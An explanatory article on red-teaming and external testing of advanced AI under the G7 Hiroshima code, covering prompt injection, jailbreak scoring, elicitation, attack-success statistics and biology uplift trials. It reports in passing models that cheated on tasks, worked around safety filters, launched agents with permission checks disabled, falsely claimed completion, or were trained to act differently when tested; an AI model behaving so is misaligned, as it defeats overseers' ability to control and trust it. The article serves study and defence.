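# Red-teaming and internal and independent external testing of advanced AI systems

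## What the G7 code asks for, and the terms it uses

Developers of advanced AI test their systems to find out what the systems can do, how they tend to behave and how easily somebody could misuse them. These structured tests are generally called evaluations. Red-teaming is the kind of evaluation in which people or programs search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. The term comes from military exercises, where a "red team" plays the enemy. Developers run many evaluations with their own staff. Governments, research groups and specialist firms run others, usually with the developer's cooperation.

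In October 2023 the G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Action 1 asks developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, partly through "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". It asks them to combine several evaluation methods, such as red-teaming. The testing "should take place in secure environments" and at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", in particular before release.

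The code is named after the May 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima. G7 leaders directed their ministers there to develop an international framework for advanced AI, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group. The ministers endorsed work on a code of conduct in a statement on 7 September, and the leaders welcomed the finished text on 30 October. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) notes that the code is voluntary.

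On the same day, the leaders also welcomed a shorter document, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. Its sentence on testing is almost identical to the code's, but only the code asks developers to document their testing measures, test in secure environments and test at several checkpoints. A UK government paper from the same month as the code listed model evaluations and red-teaming among six measures that many leading companies had already committed to in July 2023.

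### The separate demands in Action 1

The passage is short and dense, and it helps to take it apart.

"Diverse" describes "testing measures", so on a strict reading the G7 asked for varied tests, not varied testers. In practice, asking for varied tests leads to varied testers, because no single profession knows enough to test for all the risks that Action 1 lists. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems and critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination, disinformation and breaches of privacy.

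The code also calls for developers to test their own systems and for outsiders to test them too. The word "independent" applies only to the outsiders.

The G7 code gives red-teaming as an example of a method. Red-teaming alone would fall short of the "combination" of methods the code calls for, but a developer that combined other methods without red-teaming would arguably still comply.

The G7 code recommends testing and "appropriate mitigation to address identified risks and vulnerabilities" in the same sentence, so a developer that tests a system but doesn't act on the findings has done only part of what the code recommends. To support this work, developers should also make datasets, processes and design decisions traceable, document their measures, and keep the technical documentation up to date. Traceability lets a tester who finds a fault follow it back to a cause, such as a batch of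 training data.

The last two demands are that testing take place in secure environments and at several points in the system's life. In Action 2, which covers the period after release, the G7 encourages developers to consider bounties, contests or prizes for people who find and responsibly report weaknesses. In Action 3, it asks developers to publish transparency reports on significant new releases, with details of their evaluations and the results of red-teaming on the system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage".

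### What the code leaves open

Action 1 does not define a secure environment. The only explanation is in Action 6, on security controls, where the G7 asks developers to store and work with model weights "in an appropriately secure environment with limited access". (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds; whoever has a copy of them has the model.) The stated aim is to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release and unauthorised access to the model. Testing a capable model also requires protecting other people from it, which the code does not mention. This gap looks larger since the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into real computer systems, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts.

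In the G7 code, "checkpoints" are moments in the AI lifecycle at which testing should happen. The term can mislead technical readers, because engineers also use it for saved versions of a model. Testing at an early moment generally means testing an early saved version, but the G7 did not ask developers to give anyone saved versions.

The code does not define independence either. It does not specify who pays the tester, who chooses the questions, how much of the system the tester sees, or whether the tester may publish an unwelcome result. External testing in the plain sense covers testing by anyone outside the developer, including a contractor who works to the developer's instructions. Independence must also mean, at least, that the developer does not control the tester's methods, conclusions or publication. Specialists still disagree about the details. In December 2026, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing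 Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* criticised a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, partly because their employment check overlooks recent jobs and pending job offers.

The code sets no standard for how much testing is enough. It asks for measures that are "appropriate" and "commensurate to the risks", and for systems that do not pose "unreasonable risks", but it sets no minimum number of testers or hours, and no result that would oblige a developer to hold a system back. A company that tested with its own staff, hired one consultancy for a week before launch and another for a week afterwards, and fixed some of what they found could plausibly claim to have followed the passage. Some vagueness was probably needed to reach agreement, since the G7 wrote for many jurisdictions and described the text as a "living document". The OECD has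 since set up reporting under the code, and lawmakers in Europe and Illinois have written firmer requirements for outside assessment.

### The terms, worked through on one example

Suppose a company has built an assistant that can write and run code. Before selling it, the company wants to know whether someone with little training could use it to break into an office network.

The model is the trained program that turns a request into an answer, and the customer uses it as part of a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, "such as user interfaces or content filters". In the example, the system consists of the model, a chat window, a tool for running code, a filter that screens requests and answers, and a team that closes suspicious accounts.

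Safeguards are the measures that stop the assistant from giving harmful help. Here there are three. The company has trained the model to refuse certain requests, the filter blocks some of what gets past the refusals, and the account team removes persistent abusers. Only the refusals are part of the model, so a test of the model alone gives different results from a test of the whole system, and readers need to know which one the testers used. For example, in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model), OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or roughly one violation in 2,100 outputs. This estimate covers the model by itself, and OpenAI expects fewer violations in actual use because other safety layers catch some of them.

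Engineers call each copy of a model saved during training a checkpoint. If outside testers receive a checkpoint in April and the company keeps training the model and adjusting the filter until a launch in May, the testers have examined a version that no customer will use. For example, OpenAI changed the safeguards of its GPT-5.5 model after testing had turned up a problem, and reported that its own red-teaming had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly run the tests it needed to verify that final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own report that the fix worked.

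Suppose the testers ask the assistant to break into a practice network and it refuses. The refusal is evidence about the safeguards, but not about the underlying ability, which somebody might still use through a cleverer request or a stolen copy of the weights. To measure the ability itself, testers need a reduced-safeguard model, a version from which the company has removed refusals or filters. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American standards agency NIST reported in May 2026 that developers "frequently" give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Such a version is also the most dangerous one to lose, which is one reason the code's brief mention of secure environments matters so much.

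With the refusals gone, the assistant tries to enter the practice network and fails. It may be incapable of getting in, or the testers may have given it only one attempt, no suitable tools and too little computing time. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out the most a model can do, through better prompts, extra tools, longer runs or further training. Too little elicitation may produce a false negative, where testers find no danger although there is one.

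The effect of elicitation can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers evaluate AI, cites two observations from 2024. Apollo Research noted that models which fail without tools often succeed under better elicitation, and METR found that the choice of elicitation mattered much more than the choice of model version on certain multi-step tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's own rules, under which it tests with the highest capability settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI would also train the model further if it planned to release the weights. Even then, it treats one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". That seems right, because a successful break-in proves that the model can do it under the test conditions,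 while a failed attempt is rather weak evidence that it can't.

Suppose better elicitation works, and the assistant gets into the practice network. The company now knows the assistant has the capability, but not whether it would do such a thing unprompted, for example when a customer asks it to recover a lost file and the quickest way is through a colleague's account. The second question is about the assistant's tendency, or "propensity" in much of the research literature. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction, and argues that asking a model what it would do in a described scenario is a poor guide to what it does as an agent, when it can act on its own.

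Testers can measure a system's capabilities better than its tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities and that most measures of tendency are crude averages. Its experiments covered four tendencies, including risk aversion and giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge, and showed that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their tendencies differed. Testers also define "safety evaluation" differently. In Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a "safety eval" measures only the tendency to cause or contribute to harm, while many other testers also count capability tests as safety evaluations.

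Testers can also measure what a determined person can make the assistant do with its safeguards in place. Public results from Gray Swan, a testing firm, show how this differs from a tendency, which appears without any attack. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The same model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Neither figure measures how useful the model's help with a weapon would be.

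Models need testing both before and after release, because neither test replaces the other. Before release, the company can still delay the assistant, retrain it or add a filter. After release, customers use it in ways that the testers did not think of, and outsiders who had no early access can examine it. The term "before release" is imprecise, because a company's own staff may work with a model long before the public can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint shortly before launch, and argues that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally.

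### Who does the testing

The organisations that test advanced AI today fall into a few kinds:

- Developers' own teams do the work that the code calls internal testing. Anthropic, for instance, built an automated red-teaming system and, as Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records, compared it in 2026 with the results of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways past its safeguards.
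- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in addition to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.
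- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what models can do when they work on their own. It has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.
- Apollo Research is an evaluation organisation best known for its work on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend.
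- Irregular is a security firm that tests models' hacking abilities. Gray Swan, a separate company, publishes safety test results for new models and runs public red-teaming contests. Larger contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems for their clients.
- Auditors are a newer arrival. AVERI, which launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has published a framework for auditing frontier developers; according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it holds that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

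## How red-teaming works and what its results show

Red-teamers first decide what would count as a failure, such as a leaked password or usable instructions for a weapon. They then try to produce one, changing their approach as they learn how the system responds. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's flaws and weak points. According to the order, dedicated teams using "adversarial methods" most often do this work (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025).

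Nearly any critical test would fit the order's definition of red-teaming, because it lists "limitations" and undesirable behaviour, alongside misuse, among the things a red team may look for. Under a narrower definition, which is easier to apply, a test is red-teaming if a person or program chooses what to try next in order to cause a failure.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Every model gets the same questions, so their average scores can be compared. Red-teamers, by contrast, abandon a line of attack that isn't working and may spend a whole afternoon on one that partly works. This helps them find faults, but it makes their results a poor estimate of how common those faults are.

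AI red-teaming resembles penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its own computers under a written agreement about which machines they may touch. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in software and settings, and a successful break-in is usually easy to recognize. AI red-teamers mostly work through the system's ordinary inputs, such as the chat window. A model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and somebody has to judge whether the answer was harmful. The two practices overlap when the system is an agent with access to files and accounts, because its failure can amount to a real break-in.

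An audit checks an organisation against a standard. Auditors read documents, interview staff and may use red-team results as evidence. A company could pass an audit and still sell a model that breaks easily, if the standard only required it to test the model and record the results.

Practitioners define red-teaming in different ways. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at firms that test other companies' systems described it as a simulated attack to detect technical risks, while a risk manager likened it to content moderation done in advance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of the practice, and raised the concern that some exercises are done more for show than to reduce risk.

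Some automated tests are hard to classify as either red-teaming or benchmarking. Suppose a company automatically runs the same 1,000 attack prompts against each new model. The prompts are hostile, and the company may well call the run "automated red-teaming", but it is a benchmark built from earlier red-teaming because the prompts don't change in response to the model's answers. If the program instead writes new prompts based on the answers, the run is red-teaming, even though no human takes part. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated methods have made this distinction less clear. The distinction matters because a developer can train a model against a fixed set of prompts until it passes.

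If a heart specialist asks an assistant the questions that come up in an ordinary week and marks the answers, that is expert evaluation, even if half the answers are dangerous, because the specialist didn't choose the questions to expose failures. It becomes red-teaming when the specialist starts picking questions that the assistant seems likely to answer badly, even without trickery or ill will. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly says that participants in public red-teaming need no experience of attacking systems, and that they look for everyday failures and unplanned uses that experts may not anticipate, for example in other languages and cultures.

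When testers run a model with reduced safeguards on a practice network, they are trying to get it to do well, so this testing doesn't meet the definition of red-teaming. Red-teaming of the safeguards starts once they are restored.

### The early exercises

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, attacked chatbots from several companies in a public exercise. The executive order that October directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming and other tests. By then, several AI companies had published their own red-teaming practices.

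### The steps of an exercise

The developer of the example coding assistant from the previous section wants to know whether someone could use it to break into an office network.

Red-teaming starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what skills and access, and for what purpose. One attacker might be a customer with little training and an ordinary paid account. Another might plant an instruction in a document that the assistant will read while working for somebody else. This second attack is called indirect prompt injection, and much of the best recent evidence concerns it. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it worries about the problem because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and every agent that reads private data and acts for its user is exposed.

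Next the organisers decide which version of the system the testers get, which safeguards are on, and what is off limits. They also define what counts as a violation, ideally so precisely that two people would classify the same transcript in the same way. This is easier for actions than for words. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, the attacker has a concrete goal inside an isolated computing environment, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. No equivalent check exists for whether a paragraph about chemistry gave too much help.

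Small differences in how testers define a successful attack can change the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues ran both human and automated attacks on agents. A human attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. An automated attack required only that the agent complete the attacker's task. Because the humans had to meet a stricter standard, comparing the two success rates directly would be unfair to them.

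A narrow scope can also cause testers to miss faults, because a team may cover its assigned list thoroughly and still miss an important problem outside it. One tester interviewed for *Organization Matters* received a list of keywords from the organisers and said that the team's discussions did not go beyond it.

The threat model should determine who does the testing. Testing safeguards against hacking requires people who can tell a working attack from one that only looks plausible. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* identifies two common gaps: most testing is in English only, and most AI experts do not consider attacks by insiders.

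Testers then probe the model within a budget. In Anthropic's internal test, an automated attacker can make 400 calls to the model. The attacker learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A real attacker might lose the account long before the 400th call, or might have several accounts and a whole year to use them, so the budget is a guess about which case is more realistic.

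Testers should record every attempt, including the failures, along with the exact model version and settings. Readers need the failures to calculate a success rate and the version to tell whether the result still applies. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discloses that the tests of its safeguards against misuse used an earlier snapshot of the model. Anthropic was confident that the results carry over, because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots.

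Testers then score the results, and a count of successes is rarely enough. Anthropic grades a jailbreak, a deliberate way around the safeguards, on four scales: how much it adds to what attackers could already do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily somebody could find it. A jailbreak that works on one task after days of adjustment ranks far below one that anybody could copy from a forum.

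Interpreting red-teaming results takes considerable judgement, as the tests of Fable 5.1 illustrate. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that all 11 consisted of requests its policy allows. In four of them, the testers produced a working exploit, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. That may be right, but the card reports no test of it. Counting every working exploit as a failure would give four failures, whereas Anthropic's headline result is that the testers got none from Fable 5.1 alone.

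The last steps are to fix the system and test it again. Developers can retrain the model, adjust a filter or restrict a tool. Anthropic, for example, added attacks from its own automated red-teaming to the training data for the classifiers that block harmful hacking requests. Replaying the old attacks shows whether the fix stops them, but testers need new attacks to find out whether a small variation still gets through.

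The test may also need repair. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic removed two tasks from its internal hacking test, added seven, and upgraded the program that catches an attacker cheating on the task. It ran the new version on three older models as well as Fable 5.1. Without the older models' results, readers could not tell whether a change in the score came from the model or from the test.

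### People, programs and public competitions

Human experts are still the main source of new kinds of attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls manual red-teaming critical for finding them, even as automated methods become more common. But manual red-teaming is slow and expensive, and it can harm the people who do it. *Reality Check* points out that they may have to read or watch violent and toxic material.

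Automated red-teaming uses a program, usually another language model, as the attacker. It can make thousands of attempts overnight and repeat them on later models. Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, combines search with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and draws on the ideas of human testers. One weakness of this method is that the attacker may have been trained against a different model from the one being tested. For the coding test in the Opus 5 card, Gray Swan optimised Shade against earlier models, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have done better. But Shade had also practised on the same scenarios used in the test and got 200 attempts at each, and real attackers seldom have either advantage.

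Public competitions recruit a crowd and pay for results. The two largest recent ones with published numbers both tested AI agents.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 participants tried to get 22 models to break set policies, for example by revealing confidential data or taking a prohibited action. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. These totals give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, of about 3.4%. The paper's table gives an overall average of 12.7%, presumably because it counts or averages interactions differently. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt.

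The same table separates direct attacks, in which the participant addressed the model, from indirect ones, in which the attack came through other material. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%, so a test of direct attacks alone would have missed the more successful kind. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%.

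The organisers also turned a selection of the successful attacks into a benchmark. With ten queries for each forbidden behaviour, the attack success rate was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest. A year later, the benchmark was no longer useful to some developers. Anthropic dropped it in mid-2026 because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, so it could no longer be used to compare them.

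*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, He, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest devoted to indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, across 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2% of the time. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because fixed tests become outdated, the organisers plan quarterly updates from new contests. They published the competition environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, and on none of the closed models.

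The similarity between 3.4% and 3.2% means very little. The tasks, the models and the crowds were all different.

The way a red-teaming contest awards prizes affects which attacks people find. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest for human attackers, covering ten models and five defences. They paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a rival could take the money by finding a shorter one. The top seven competitors received between $250 and $8,000. Rules like these encourage competitors to keep looking after their first success, which is valuable, but they also produce unusually short attacks that are not a representative sample of what criminals would send.

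### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

One successful red-teaming attack shows that the safeguards can fail, however many other people try without success, just as one success on a capability test shows that a model can do the task. People may still disagree about how serious the failure is and how often it would happen.

A run of failed attempts proves much less, and two formulas show how much less under ideal conditions.

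Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives about 63%, so a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. The attacker's chance of success passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

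The second formula works in reverse, giving an upper limit on the true success rate when all n random attempts have failed. The usual limit is the rate p at which all n attempts would fail only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 random attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

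That is a weak assurance for a popular product. At a rate just under 1%, nearly 10,000 of every million harmful attempts would succeed. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million random attempts with no successes.

Red-teaming deliberately breaks the assumptions behind both formulas, because good testers learn as they go. The fiftieth attempt builds on the previous 49 and may be much more likely to succeed than the first, in which case a forecast from the early attempts will be too low. But a tester who is stuck on one bad idea can make 300 attempts that reveal little more than a single attempt would.

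The scenarios also differ in difficulty, which causes an error in the opposite direction by making the first formula overestimate how often repeated attempts succeed. If attacks always succeed in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average success rate is 10%. The first formula then predicts that ten attempts will succeed at least once in about 65% of scenarios, but the actual figure is 10%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

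Shade attacked Claude Opus 5 in tests of computer use, in which the model operates a screen as a person would. It made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, about nine of the scenarios would be expected to have at least one success, but all of the successes came from one scenario.

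Another problem with the rule of three is that its limit applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made. Red-teamers do not sample at random from everything attackers will ever try, so 300 failures of older methods put no limit on how well a method invented later will work.

A large number of attempts can be less informative than it seems. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. With the product's strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were all independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment probably tend to succeed or fail together. If each environment counts as only one independent test, the limit is about 2.3%. According to the later card for Fable 5.1, the attacks in its browser test came from testing an older model, Opus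 4.7, so attacks made for the newer models could succeed more often.

A clean result from a red team therefore means that particular people or programs, with a known amount of time and access, did not find a failure. It is stronger evidence when the testers were skilled and made a large effort. Three outside firms tested Opus 5's safeguards against hacking, and the model's card reports that only one of them completed any of the set tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and neither did Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 150 attempts at each task.

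### Success rates in recent system cards

Some developers now publish success rates for both single and repeated attempts. The figures below are all for prompt injection. The fourth column shows the result of applying the first formula to the single-attempt rate. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's cards.

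| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Same model and benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | Anthropic |
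| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, enlarged benchmark, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, enlarged benchmark, September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1% | Anthropic |

In most rows, the actual success rate after many attempts is well below the forecast, as expected if some scenarios are much easier to break than others. The forecast for Fable 5.1, which uses the unrounded rate of five successes in 7,124 runs, fits well. With so few successes, differences between scenarios can barely show in the results.

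The repeated-attempt rates are still more useful for judging risk from a determined attacker. Given 100 attempts, an attacker breaks Opus 4.5 more often than not, but a reader who saw only the 4.7% rate for a single attempt might think the model fairly safe.

The figures also depend heavily on the test. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the 2026 public contest and 4.7% of the time for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. The contest counted every attempt, including participants' failed experiments, while The Decoder describes the benchmark's attacks as "very strong". For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, compared with the 17.8% success rate for a single attempt when the model operated a screen.

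Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but the test changed between the two measurements, so the rise does not necessarily mean the model became worse. Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic also changed which safeguards were on. Both figures are correct, but a buyer should not compare one model's July figure with another model's September figure.

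Comparisons between companies need still more care. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's specific protections against prompt injection, but tested rival models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards. It selected attacks that worked across several models. Models targeted in the contest that supplied the attacks tend to score worse, because participants tailored some of the attacks to them. For this reason, Anthropic's July card warns against direct comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the September card leaves out the models targeted in the contests. The gap between Claude and the other models is probably too large for these problems to explain fully. In September, the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

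A model can be much easier to attack on its own than as part of a system with safeguards. In the July card's browser tests, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. The second result is weak evidence of how well attacks would work against something else a customer built on the same model.

Progress on one kind of attack does not guarantee progress on another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. But in coding and computer-use tests run without the production safeguards, it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

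In a comparison from mid-2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate of prompt injection attacks rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. In July 2026, a competitor's system card included some repeated-attempt rates for OpenAI's models.

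## What other methods add and how they are combined

Red-teaming can prove that a system fails, but it is a poor guide to how often the system fails in ordinary use or what the model could do without its safeguards. Six other methods help fill these gaps.

| Method | Question it answers | How testers run it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | How well does the model do on a fixed set of tasks? | A program asks the questions and scores the answers | Good scores on paper may not carry over to practice, and refusals can look like ignorance |
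| Long agent tasks and cyber ranges | What can the model carry through by itself? | The model gets a goal, tools and hours of computing time | A shortcut counts as success, or a missing tool causes failure |
| Human trials | How much more can people do with the model than without it? | Testers assign people at random to work with or without AI | Too few participants, and newer models by the time the results arrive |
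| Tests of tendencies | What does the model do when nobody is attacking it? | Testers stage situations that offer a chance to misbehave | The model recognises the staging |
| Inspection of internals | What is going on in the model that its answers don't show? | Researchers read or alter the model's internal activity | Researchers misread the signal |
| Monitoring after release | What happens in real use? | The developer scans conversations and actions | The scan misses things, or the harm comes first |

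Automated tests are the easiest to repeat. A developer can run the same thousand questions on every checkpoint, and outsiders can run public benchmarks on any released model. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, which gives outside testers guidance on these tests. The network warns that automated scoring draws testers towards what a machine can score, which may not be what they wanted to measure. It asks them to check automatic graders against human judgements on a sample of answers, to record whether the safeguards were on, and to read transcripts as well as total scores.

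The guidance covers only existing automated evaluations. It does not cover red-teaming, agent tasks, tests of tendencies, human trials or the interpretation of results. The network suggests combining several methods in a "layered" approach, but it gives no advice on what to conclude when the methods produce conflicting results.

Refusals are a common source of error in automated tests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared an unreleased model with others on two sets of biology questions. Only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher after a correction for refusals, and both had refused between 35% and 90% of the test questions. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would have given misleadingly low scores to two of the most knowledgeable models. Leaving out the refused questions could inflate scores, because the remaining ones may be easier.

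Long agent tasks show whether a model can follow a plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. On a cyber range, testers give the model a starting point in a simulated network, some tools and a goal, and record how far it gets. A range without active defenders makes a break-in look easier than it would be on a guarded network.

Tests of a model's tendencies often give mixed results that a single average would hide. In Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

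Inspecting a model's internals can reveal a tendency that ordinary tests miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This kind of work requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers don't have.

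Monitoring can start before public release, while the developer's staff are using the model. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A test with 3,000 completions would have only about a 26% chance of catching a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 completions. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners, alongside its own evaluations and red-teaming for biology and hacking.

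### Biological misuse, method by method

Knowledge tests are the quickest way to start assessing whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. According to a post for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Until then, companies could cite below-expert scores to help rule out the danger. The post's author argues that this no longer works, because models now beat experts on most such tests. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an average of 0.221 for experts.

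A high score doesn't prove that the danger exists, because building a weapon takes more than correct answers. Two studies from February 2026 tested what people with little biology experience could do with a model's help, and their results differed widely.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models and the rest had only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the rest (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

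*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

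The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that the models were harmless. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

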